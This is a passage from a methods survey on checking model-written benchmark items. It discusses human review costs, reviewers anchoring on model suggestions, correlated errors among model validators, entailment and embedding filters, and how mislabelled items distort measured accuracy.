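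Only 58% of the seeds passed the first step, and 17.8% of the seeds that ChatGPT wrote contained factual errors. Without this step, a harmless rewording of a false seed could have entered the set as "consistent". The step also avoids NLI4CT-P's problem with contradictions of false originals, because every seed that passed is true.

Judging a small edit is easier than judging a whole summary because the annotator has just read the document and checked the unchanged text, so they only need to compare the changed words with the document. Giving GPT-4 the seed summary also raised its accuracy, averaged over the two labels, from 82.4% to 88.9%, close to the estimated human score of 90.9%.

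People who judge whole summaries miss errors. Laban and colleagues looked at 101 summaries that were labelled "consistent" in AggreFact, an older evaluation set, but that GPT-4 had classified as inconsistent. For 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error.

Annotating SummEdits took about 150 hours and cost about $3,000. That is roughly 85 seconds for each of the 6,348 finished items, including time spent reading documents and working on edits that were later removed. An earlier set took an estimated 30 minutes per summary. At that rate, adding a new kind of text would cost about $6,000 instead of $300, so the estimated saving is twentyfold.

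The saving is per item, though, and items from the same seed aren't independent. Most kinds of text started with 40 documents, of which about 23 would have passed the first step, so each seed produced around 27 items. Testing a model on these is less informative than testing it on 27 summaries of different documents. If the annotator misunderstood the document, that could also affect all 27 labels.

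More than one person labelled at least 20% of the items for each kind of text. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. The average rose to 0.92 when items that any annotator had called borderline were excluded. But items with only one annotator had no second person to call them borderline, so the finished set probably contains some doubtful items like those excluded from the 0.92 calculation.

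### Labelling without the intended answer

*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) combined model-written items with new human labels before SummEdits did. GPT-3 wrote each new premise–statement pair by imitating a group of existing pairs that all had the same label. Each new pair therefore had an intended label, but Liu and colleagues ignored it. Two crowd workers separately read each pair, could make small revisions, and then had to either label the pair or discard it.

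The workers reviewed 118,724 pairs, and 107,885 (91%) remained in the finished set. The pool had equal numbers of each intended label, but only 16,142 of the finished pairs (15%) are contradictions. If a third of the reviewed pairs, about 39,600, were meant to be contradictions, then at least 59% of those were relabelled or discarded. GPT-3 was a weak writer by today's standards, and newer models would surely do better. But if the pairs had kept their intended labels, most of these failures could have become wrong labels in the dataset.

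Labelling afresh also exposes pairs that have no single right answer. In one example, the premise is that violent crime has dropped "by almost half", and the statement is that it has not dropped by half. One worker chose entailment and the other contradiction.

For pairs that neither worker revised, the kappa between their labels was 0.60. That corresponds to disagreement on about 24% of the pairs, if both workers used the three labels in the same proportions as the finished set. When the workers disagreed, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random. They had considered asking a third person, but when two of the researchers labelled 80 disputed pairs, they agreed on only 49%.

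WANLI is mainly training data, but 5,000 of its pairs form a test set labelled using the same rule. For a test set, it seems better to remove disputed items, as SummEdits does, or accept both answers.

Revision was less useful than labelling. The workers had instructions to make small changes and keep the pair challenging, but many of their revisions greatly simplified it. Some brought back the patterns that let models guess the label in older datasets. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a revision only if both workers had revised the pair, and just 3.5% of the finished pairs are revised. The useful revisions often replaced a vague pronoun or clarified a reference to time.

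Reviewing every pair twice, at 12 cents per review, cost about $28,500, far more than the $678 spent on generating the text with GPT-3. Reviewers earned a median of $22.72 an hour, which implies that they spent about 19 seconds on each review. That may be long enough to check two short sentences, but it wouldn't be for a clinical trial report.

### Sending items back with reasons

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to turn Korean exam questions into new ones that require the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. For each original, the model first listed the facts and rules the new question could rely on. These rewrites change more than a paraphrase does, but reviewers similarly have to check that one property stayed the same while another changed.

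| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.5 | 1,964 |
| Passed the automatic checks, some after a revision | 623 |
| Reviewed by people | 301 |
| Accepted at once | 252 |
| Accepted after revision | 35 |
| Finished set | 287 |

Human review accounts for little of the drop from 1,964 questions to 287, since reviewers permanently rejected only 14. Automatic checks removed 1,341, partly because a question passed only if a weaker model got it wrong. Another 322 passed those checks but were never reviewed, because the number of questions per original was limited and time and money were short.

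Reviewers first saw the question and its answer without the list of knowledge, and judged whether the question was readable and realistic and whether its form gave the answer away. They then saw the list and judged whether it supported the answer. If they had seen the list earlier, they might have found a confusing question clear because they already knew what it meant.

Reviewers had to give a reason for every rating below the top one. GPT-5.5 used these reasons to revise 49 rejected questions, and reviewers then accepted 35 of them. Of the 14 that failed again, 8 had a fault that the revision had introduced. Anyone who assumed the revisions had worked would have kept all 14.

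The number of reviewers may also have mattered. In the first batch, two reviewers judged each question and either could reject it. Of 37 revised questions, 23 passed. In the second batch, with one reviewer per question, all 12 passed. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 100, although the batches may have differed in other ways. A single reviewer may be too willing to accept a revision that responds to their own complaint.

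The most common fault was poor readability, which affected 7% of the reviewed questions. Only 2% failed because the listed knowledge didn't support the answer. The reviewers were professional annotators, and the questions covered subjects such as medicine and law. A model had written the list of knowledge, so a false statement in it could make a wrong answer look well supported.

### Checking finished sets

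An audit after publication can show what the original review missed, or what happens when a set was never reviewed. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined twelve Icelandic evaluation sets. Three of the researchers rated up to 250 items from each set as valid, flawed (for example, misspelled) or severely flawed. Severe flaws included wrong answers and very poor machine translation.

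The closest comparison is between two sets of questions that models wrote from Wikipedia articles. People had checked and corrected the questions in IcelandicQA, but not those in MultiWikiQA-IS. Fewer than half of the sampled MultiWikiQA-IS items were valid. The share was much higher in IcelandicQA, though it also had some errors. One MultiWikiQA-IS question asks which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and never mentions a Sigurjón, but the recorded answer is Salvör's parents.

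This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because GPT-4o wrote the questions in one set and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote those in the other. Some of the "flawed" items have only language errors, which may not change the answer. The raters agreed moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters, was 0.71 for the unchecked set and 0.54 for the checked one.

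Machine-translated sets did worst. The sample from a translation of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had no valid items. The sample from WinoGrande-IS, which human translators produced, had no severely flawed items. But papers' claims of human translation aren't always reliable. The paper on Belebele, a reading test, reports using only human translators, yet one answer option in the Icelandic version translates the country Turkey as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

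*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether models know the limits of their own abilities, using questions that models wrote and checked. To guard against simply agreeing with the recorded labels, Wang labelled 420 items with the automatic scores hidden, then compared the new labels with the scores. They disagreed on 42 items. In 40 cases a program had failed to read an answer correctly. Of the other two items, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong label.

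One wrong label in 420 audited items is an error rate of 0.24%, but this average is misleading because more than half of the items came from one experiment, while the wrong label was among only 50 from another, where the rate is 2%. The published agreement rates imply 43 disagreements, one of which has no recorded cause. A misread answer isn't a labelling error, but it can change a model's score just as much.

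The scores were hidden, so they could not influence Wang's first judgement, but Wang saw both answers when deciding what caused each disagreement. Five raters later labelled 600 items without seeing the automatic scores, and all five agreed on 85.5% of them.

### When the reviewer sees the answer first

A reviewer who sees a fluent rewrite labelled "contradiction" may look for reasons to agree. Psychologists call this pull towards a first suggestion "anchoring". Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it with 410 crowd workers, who marked which themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in quotes from community conversations. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions. Five people labelled each quote.

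| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1, with the majority's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The third row matters most for evaluation sets. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its score rose by 0.32 because people had seen those labels as suggestions before writing the answer key. The suggestions didn't save time, although the workers who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't make much difference.

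The second row shows how agreement rates can mislead. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement caused by both reviewers seeing the same suggestion. If reviewers could see the intended label, a high kappa may partly reflect the label's influence on their judgements.

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts also moved towards a model's suggestions, though crowd workers might be easier to sway. The experts' labels for transcripts matched the model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

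*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports more reassuring results. Students accepted suggested labels at a steady rate, with one group accepting 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, and another accepting 68% and then 69%. The paper concludes that they remained critical. The steady rate suggests that their trust didn't grow, but it can't show whether the suggestions influenced them from the start. The better evidence is that students who saw suggestions were also more accurate. Good suggestions can improve labels, so a shift towards the model's labels isn't always a mistake.

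*Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people check an AI's annotations of emissions tables, a task with right and wrong answers. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how people treated the next seven tables. When people had to do the extra work of supplying a correction for every annotation they marked as wrong, they corrected fewer annotations and missed more errors, though they also changed fewer correct annotations. People with a low opinion of AI were more accurate overall, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

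In any review where rejecting an item takes more effort than accepting it, reviewers have a reason to find bad items acceptable. This applies when they have to rewrite the paraphrase, or explain the rejection in writing, as in KLEAR. One remedy would be to collect all the yes-or-no judgements first and ask for corrections or reasons later.

None of these experiments tested paraphrases or contradictions. Anchoring is probably weaker for simple rewrites, because a reviewer is harder to influence when judging whether "two weeks" means "14 days" than when judging whether a quote expresses mistrust. It could still be strong where the meaning is a matter of degree, as with the synonym paraphrases on which Chataigner and colleagues' annotators often disagreed. Hiding the intended label until the reviewer has chosen one is an easy precaution.

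### Estimating what reviewers missed

A rejection rate shows how many items reviewers turned down, not how many faults they overlooked. Two independent reviews allow a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one reviewer finds $n_A$ faulty rewrites, the other finds $n_B$, and $m$ of these are the same. If the second reviewer is equally likely to notice a fault whether or not the first one did, the share of the first reviewer's faults that the second also finds should match the share of all $N$ faults:

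$$\frac{m}{n_A} = \frac{n_B}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m}$$

The two reviewers in the earlier kappa example each rejected 10 of 100 rewrites and had 5 rejections in common. If all their rejections are right, the estimate is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20 faulty rewrites. Together they found 15, so about 5 are still in the set.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults, as they might when both see the same misleading label. With 8 rejections in common, the formula gives 12.5 faults in total, of which the reviewers found 12. The review would look nearly perfect even if both reviewers had missed another 20 faults.

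Planting known faults avoids this problem. *Bias in the Loop* could count missed errors because the researchers knew where the errors were. A builder could mix 50 deliberately faulty rewrites into the review. If reviewers catch 40, they probably also miss about a fifth of the real faults, provided the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

### What a dataset paper should publish

The cases above suggest a minimum record, most of which a builder can collect during the review at little cost:

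- How many items entered and left each stage, with separate counts for those that people rejected, those that programs rejected, and those dropped to save time or money.
- Who the reviewers were, what they knew about the subject, and how long they spent on each item.
- What they could see, including the premise, the original item and the intended label, and whether they saw the label before or after making their own judgement.
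- The written guidelines, including the rule for borderline items.
- How many people judged each item and how the builder settled disagreements. A reader of WANLI needs to know that some of its labels are random choices.
- Agreement between reviewers before any discussion and before the removal of disputed items.
- How many items had each kind of fault, with wrong labels counted separately from awkward wording.
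- How many items people or models revised, and whether anyone reviewed the new versions.
- The result of an audit with the recorded labels hidden, including the size of the sample from each part of the set and the cause of every disagreement.
- The generator's original output, the final text and each reviewer's verdict, so that other researchers can repeat the checks.

The record should also list the checks the builder didn't finish. MIRROR's documentation, for example, discloses that a planned check of the answers to 597 tasks was incomplete when Wang submitted the paper, and that some of those answers may be wrong.

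## Can repeated generation or a second model replace human review?

One person would need about 118 hours to review the 5,000 rewrites in the NLI4CT-P test set at 85 seconds per item, the rate reported in SummEdits. Running the generator again or having a second model check its output would take very little human time by comparison. Whether either method can replace human review depends largely on whether models make their mistakes independently.

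### Three outputs for one original

Builders who generate several rewrites of the same original may use them all as test items, keep only the best one, or treat agreement among them as a sign that they are right. NLI4CT-P uses all three versions of each paraphrase and contradiction as test items, and Jullien and colleagues report no test of whether the versions agree. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* likewise uses five paraphrases of each of about 54,000 questions as test items.

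Suppose a generator gets 10% of its rewrites wrong and writes three per original. The table gives the share of originals for which something goes wrong:

| Use of the three outputs | What goes wrong | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All become test items | At least one is faulty | 27% | 10% |
| Someone picks the best | All three are faulty | 0.1% | 10% |
| Agreement counts as proof | All three are faulty and agree | At most 0.1% | Up to 10% |

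If the failures are independent, all three rewrites fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 1,000. If the failures have a shared cause, such as a bad example in the prompt, all three rewrites of an original fail together. Even if only half of the failures have a shared cause, all three rewrites fail for about 5% of originals, 50 times as often as if the failures were independent.

In NLI4CT-P, the prompt could have caused the same error in several paraphrases. ChatGPT wrote the three paraphrases in one response, and two of the three worked examples in its prompt narrowed the original claim. If ChatGPT copied that pattern in one paraphrase, it could easily have done so in all three, and comparing them might not have revealed the error.

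Picking the best output also requires a person or program that can recognise it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, a 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, a program compares the numbers in each paraphrase with those in the original question and repeats the request until they match. This catches changed figures, but it would also reject "2 weeks" for "14 days" and accept a paraphrase that swaps two groups' figures. Repeating the request doesn't help with errors the check can't detect, such as that swap.

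### When a model agrees with itself

A builder can also ask a model several times whether a rewrite is valid. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of shop listings described the same product. Over five runs on 200 pairs, its answers agreed 99.7% of the time. Its F1 on the full set of 2,194 pairs was 0.948, so it made mistakes, but repeating the question would have exposed few of them.

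Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked models trivia and science questions, collected each model's most likely answer plus 15 random samples per question, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. They then tested a method that treats variation among the samples as a sign of error. Given one wrong and one right answer, the method rated the wrong one as more doubtful 82–92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 36–54% when they were self-consistent, compared with 50% for guessing.

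The poor result is almost true by definition, since a method that looks for differences between samples can't find self-consistent errors, which repeat in every sample. The more worrying finding is that larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, even though they made fewer errors that varied. Checking for agreement between samples therefore catches a smaller share of errors as models improve.

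On hard questions, agreement can be a very weak sign of correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that students in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement was still associated with correctness for every model and prompt that Ding examined. Judging a paraphrase is usually much easier than answering a GPQA question, so validators should make fewer errors.

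Rewording a question is a harder test of a model's consistency than repeating it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for four models on three evaluation sets. Rewording changed whether the answer was right more often than repetition did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and evaluation set. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correctness differed between two samples of the same wording 6.6% of the time and between two wordings 17.2% of the time. A builder who wants to know how stable a model validator is should reword its instructions.

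### Checking entailment in both directions

Two sentences mean the same if each entails the other, and small classifiers trained on premise–statement pairs can test this cheaply. The check takes three steps:

1. Give the classifier the original as the premise and the rewrite as the statement, and record the probability of entailment.
2. Swap the two and record the probability again.
3. Keep the rewrite only if both probabilities exceed a threshold.

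The second step catches lost detail. "The protocol lasts 14 days" entails "The protocol lasts more than a week", but not the reverse, so a good classifier would reject the second sentence as a paraphrase of the first.

The pipeline in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* uses a threshold of 0.75. It generates paraphrases and removes near-copies in the same way as *Same Question, Different Answers*. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini then judge whether the meaning is the same, and the paraphrases that pass go through the two-way entailment check. People judged 1,072 pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 97–98% of them, depending on the evaluation set. This is good evidence that few bad paraphrases get through. But Faghih and colleagues describe the human review as a check of retained paraphrases, so it can't show how many good ones the pipeline removed. They also don't report how many paraphrases were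 valid before filtering, so we don't know how much each step contributed.

The two-way check is also stricter than necessary to keep labels correct. The 1,500 NLI4CT-P statements with an added definition keep their original labels, but they should all fail the check because the original statement doesn't entail the definition.

For contradictions, a builder can keep only the pairs that the classifier confidently labels as contradictions. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) does this with sentences altered by rule. Its system turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. For example, it can add a negation, or swap the biter and the bitten in "The snake bites the tiger". An entailment model then compares the new sentence with the original, and the system keeps the pair only if the model is more than 90% confident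 that they contradict.

Two annotators judged 200 of the resulting pairs and found that the meaning differed in 98–100% of them and that the new sentence was less fluent in 34–45%. But sentences can differ in meaning without contradicting each other. For example, "The snake bites" and "The snake bites the tiger" can both be true. The annotators saw only pairs that had passed the filter, so their judgments don't show how much the filter helped.

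A high threshold probably also favours obvious edits. Negations and antonyms make up two thirds of the finished pairs, while replacing a word with a more general one, such as "snake" with "animal", accounts for only 5–8%.

Even a rewrite that passes the 90% threshold can have the wrong label if the original statement is false, because a contradiction of a false statement may be true.

### Why similarity scores miss numbers and negations

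Many pipelines use embedding similarity, which is cheaper still. A program measures the angle between the vectors $u$ and $v$, the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for the two sentences:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two texts' embedding vectors point in the same direction. Embedding models learn largely to place texts about the same subject close together. "The protocol lasts 14 days" and "The protocol does not last 14 days" share a subject and nearly all their words, so they can score high despite having opposite meanings.

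Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models on their altered sentences. In 29% of cases, a negated sentence scored at least as high for similarity to the original as a genuine paraphrase did. The figure was 31% for antonyms and 21% for swapped roles.

Numbers are at least as difficult. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports that 13 embedding models averaged 54% on a test of numerical details in text, where guessing would give 50%. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity scores of 19 out of 24 models tracked how numbers were written more closely than they tracked the numbers' values. A filter built on such a model might well score "15 days" higher than "two weeks" as a paraphrase of "14 days".

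Tuning the threshold doesn't solve this. *SPARTA* (2025), which searches for paraphrases that make models fail, includes a test of thresholds against human labels. At the chosen threshold of 0.825, a third of the pairs that passed weren't paraphrases. Ordinary paraphrases would probably give a better result, but Chataigner and colleagues found that filters relying partly on similarity did little for some kinds of rewrite.

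Similarity is still useful for finding outputs unrelated to the original, such as an answer to a question instead of a paraphrase of it.

### Answering the rewritten item afresh

None of these checks uses the premise, which is the trial report. A model validator can check the new statement against it. The validator receives the report and the statement, without the label inherited from the original, and classifies the statement as true or false. A program flags any answer that differs from the inherited label. This could catch a contradiction that accidentally corrects a false original.

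Builders often generate many more candidates than they need and then filter them. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which varies school mathematics problems, filters candidates in its strictest setting mainly by whether models outside the generation process all give the same answer. Suppose 10% of 1,000 candidates are faulty, and a filter removes 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the good ones. That leaves 720 good items and 20 faulty ones, an error rate of 2.7%. A second filter lowers the error rate further only if it detects faults that the first one missed.

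Losing the 180 good items in this example also matters. If the filter removed them because the validator got them wrong, other models would probably get such items wrong too.

### How independent is a second model?

There is some evidence that different models make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in the study by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But the questions were open-ended, so many wrong answers were possible. A validator usually chooses between two or three labels, so two models that are both wrong will often choose the same one.

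Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task much closer to checking rewrites. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 premise–statement pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

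$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong in 9.1% of cases.

Many of these pairs have no clear answer, since at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of them. That explains much of the models' low accuracy, but not the correlation between their errors, because even on those 179 pairs the panel was only as informative as 2.7 independent judges. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

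All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and in about half of these they labeled the pair a contradiction when people didn't. A panel of models that shared this error would too often approve rewrites that were meant to contradict the original but don't, and those are the rewrites that most need checking.

### Who notices a bad label?

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) compared model validators with human ones. They used sets of sentence pairs, such as BLiMP in English, in which one sentence is meant to be more acceptable than the other. A tested model passes an item if it gives a higher probability to the sentence meant to be more acceptable.

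About 20 crowd workers had judged each of 348 BLiMP pairs, and 12 native speakers had judged each of 1,693 pairs in a Quebec French set, QFrBLiMP. Tang and Qu count a label as rejected if half or fewer of the judges chose the intended sentence, which was the case for 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna served as validators. In one condition they chose the better sentence of each pair (forced choice), and in another they rated every sentence separately from 1 to 5. Tang and Qu scored these validators, and panels of one, three and five people, against the remaining human judges:

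| Validator | English: agreed with majority | English: rejected labels caught | French: agreed with majority | French: rejected labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 86% | 50% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 91% | 50% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 93% | 49% |
| Models, forced choice | 94–95% | 9–20% | 90–91% | 38–46% |
| Models, rating | 81–90% | 38–52% | 74–79% | 68–75% |

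On the English pairs, the forced-choice models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but caught far fewer rejected labels than one person. This can happen because most labels are right. A program that approved every label would agree with the majority on about 95% of the English pairs without catching any rejected labels.

The rating models caught more but raised many false alarms. In both languages, no model validator scored higher than three people on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. That comparison is uncertain because the English data had only 19 rejected labels, and Tang and Qu call the result of their preregistered test on that data a "weak pass".

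They later showed the models the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. This caught 28–40% of the rejected English labels. The best model's reported F1 was slightly higher than one person's, at 0.244 against 0.239, although the paper states that the models' F1 was never higher.

### Filtering that favours the tested models

Tang and Qu then gave the pairs to ten small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). Among pairs whose label people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those that the main filter, the Gemini ratings, flagged than on those it accepted. Accuracy was lower on flagged pairs for all 70 combinations of a tested model and a validator.

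In one French pair, almost all the human judges preferred "copinages" to the English loanword "plugs", but most of the tested models chose "plugs". Of the seven validators (the three models under both methods, plus a panel), six flagged the pair. If a builder removed it, the set would lose a valid item that most of the tested models get wrong.

Part of the 18.9-point gap reflects difficulty, because pairs that a person wrongly flags are hard for models too. The gap was 13.7 points for pairs that one person flagged and 21.7 for pairs that a majority of three flagged. The main filter's gap was clearly larger than one person's but not clearly different from the majority's. The forced-choice validators' gaps of 27 to 30 points in this comparison are stronger evidence of a bias towards models.

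Removing everything the main filter flagged raised the tested models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of random pairs. Part of that rise is legitimate, since removing wrong labels should raise scores. But people had rejected only 85 of the 426 French pairs that the filter removed. The models scored 3.4 points higher on the French set filtered this way than on the one filtered by people, although their average scores on the two English sets were the same. The ranking of the ten models barely changed.

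Tang and Qu fixed the prompts, the filter and the criteria for success before running a third test, on Dutch pairs. The gap was 13.4 points, and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did. However, there was no longer clear evidence that the pairs flagged by the main filter were harder than those flagged by one person.

All of this evidence is about which sentence sounds better. Dialects differ on that, and a rejected label isn't always wrong. Whether "two weeks" means "14 days" is less a matter of taste, so the bias could be smaller for paraphrases and contradictions. It could also be larger if the tested models resemble the validator more closely than these ten did. Nobody seems to have run the same test on rewrites.

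### The instructions decide what counts as an error

A validator can also apply the wrong standard consistently. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines sets that test whether a method can spot false answers from a language model. In these sets, a program or model usually labels each answer by comparing it with a short reference answer.

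Suppose the reference answer to a question about France's capital is "Paris", and a model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The addition is true, but the reference doesn't support it. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven model judges with two instructions. The first was to check whether the reference supported the whole answer, and the second was to check whether the answer contained a contradiction or a false claim. One person had labelled all 900 answers by the second standard, and another person who relabelled 300 of them agreed well (kappa 0.81).

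| Judge | Errors when asked about support | Errors when asked about falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 385 of 900 | 123 of 900 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 127 of 900 | 112 of 900 |

Of GPT-5.4's 385 errors, 381 were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same instruction less strictly, so using a strong model doesn't guarantee that the intended standard is applied. A longer version of the better instruction didn't consistently improve results. An entailment classifier with a fixed threshold, which can only test for support, disagreed with the human labels on more than half of the answers (474).

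These errors count as errors only because the human labels were about falsehood. Someone testing summaries of a document may instead want to know whether the source supports them. People who build rewrites must similarly choose whether to require an identical meaning or only the same correct answer, as with the questions that had a biography added.

### Using models to direct human attention

Model validators have real advantages. They can read every item with its full premise, which few review budgets allow for people, and they can do it again each time the builder changes the prompt. They can also tell reviewers where to look. The counts from Tang and Qu show what would happen if people reviewed only the pairs that the main filter flagged:

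| Set | Pairs for people to review | Rejected labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31 of 348 (9%) | 8 of 19 |
| Quebec French | 426 of 1,693 (25%) | 85 of 112 |
| Dutch | 69 of 756 (9%) | 19 of 38 |

In French, people would find three quarters of the rejected labels by reviewing a quarter of the set. The filter is therefore quite useful for choosing which pairs people should review, even though it is a poor replacement for their review. Tang and Qu also recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

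*Tampered ML* (2026) supports this with a different kind of meaning-altering rewrite, one that adds a flaw to the design of a research experiment. Among the items they reviewed, human validators confirmed 93% of those that at least two of three leading models had solved, but only 66% of those that all three had missed. Items that models miss deserve a closer look, but deleting them all would remove about two good items for every doubtful one.

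In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of models checked machine-made labels for online shop products. Estimated accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.9% after the labels the panel disputed were adjudicated. However, about 2.4% of the labels the panel accepted were wrong, and these stayed in the data.

Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the items that the models accepted. In the French set, 27 of the 1,267 pairs that the filter passed have rejected labels. A random sample of 100 would miss all 27 about one time in nine, so finding no errors in the sample wouldn't show that the rest of the set is free of them.

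## How much do wrong labels distort the scores?

Even careful checking leaves some wrong labels in an evaluation set. In the Quebec French set, native speakers rejected the labels of about 2% of the pairs that the model filter accepted. An error rate of 2% can lower a good model's score by 2 points, by 8 points or not at all, depending on how the builder computes the score and whether the model's wrong answers match the wrong labels.

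### When the mistakes are unrelated

Take a task with two possible answers, a model with true accuracy $a$, and an answer key in which a share $e$ of the labels are wrong. The model gets a point if its answer and the label are both right. It also gets a point if both are wrong, because with only two answers, two wrong ones must match. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, its measured accuracy is:

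$$(1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a) = a - e(2a-1)$$

With 5% wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.90, or 90.5%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. Every gap is multiplied by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the share of wrong labels, so on average the models stay in the same order. But if both models answer the same items, the builder needs about 1/0.9², or 1.23, times as many items to detect the difference as reliably.

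The loss shrinks from 5 points for a perfect model to zero for one that guesses. A builder who knows $e$ can calculate the true accuracy from the measured accuracy $m$ as $(m-e)/(1-2e)$.

### When the model repeats the wrong label

A model that overlooks the same change of meaning as the generator will often give the answer that the faulty key expects. If $a$ is now the accuracy on correctly labelled items and $s$ is how often the model repeats a wrong label, the score is:

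$$(1-e)\,a + e\,s$$

This is higher than $a$ whenever $s$ is higher than $a$. With 5% wrong labels, a model with $a$ = 90% that repeats every wrong label scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05, or 90.5%. The 95% model above gets the same score, although the weaker model answers only 85.5% of all items correctly.

Northcutt and colleagues found an early example in image recognition. On ImageNet pictures with wrong labels, larger networks matched the wrong label more often than smaller networks did, and matched the corrected label less often. The larger networks had learned the dataset's systematic errors better.

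Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, measured something close to $s$ for language models. Item response theory comes from educational testing, and estimates the ability of the test takers and the properties of the questions together. The probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the recorded answer to an item is:

$$P = c + \frac{u-c}{1+\exp(-k(\theta-b))}$$

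Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $k$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and $c$ and $u$ are the match rates of very weak and very strong models. Land and Bikel fitted this curve to each item twice, with $u = 1$ and with $u = 0$. They flagged the item if the $u = 0$ curve fitted better, because that means stronger models match the recorded answer less often than weaker ones.

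Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to about 19,000 items to flag 874 of them, or 5%, as possibly mislabelled. GPT-5.4 reviewed other models' arguments for and against each recorded answer and classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. The method can't distinguish items with wrong labels from correctly labelled items that only capable models get wrong. It flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, whose labels Land and Bikel assume to be right.

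Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates the quality of answers, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in sets about which answer is better, while similar models agreed with 38%. At $e$ = 5%, that difference in $s$ adds 2 points to its score. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the items in one part of a set called RM-Bench, where the same difference would add about 13 points. The model may have seen the labels during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these sets.

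### What happened when people cleaned the labels

Vendrow and colleagues call their cleaned evaluation sets "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. In their sample of 300 SVAMP arithmetic problems, they removed 27 and relabelled 3. Models averaged 18.8 errors before the cleaning and 4.3 afterwards, so about three quarters of the apparent errors came from faults in the test.

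The average model lost only about 14.5 points out of 300 on those 30 flawed problems, because it matched the recorded answer on about half of them. In GSM8K, another arithmetic set, 27 of 300 problems (9%) were flawed, but the average model lost only about 5 points on them, or less than 2% of the total. Many of these problems were ambiguous, and models often chose the interpretation that matched the answer key. The real number of flaws may be higher, because this method misses any flawed question on which all the models agree with the key.

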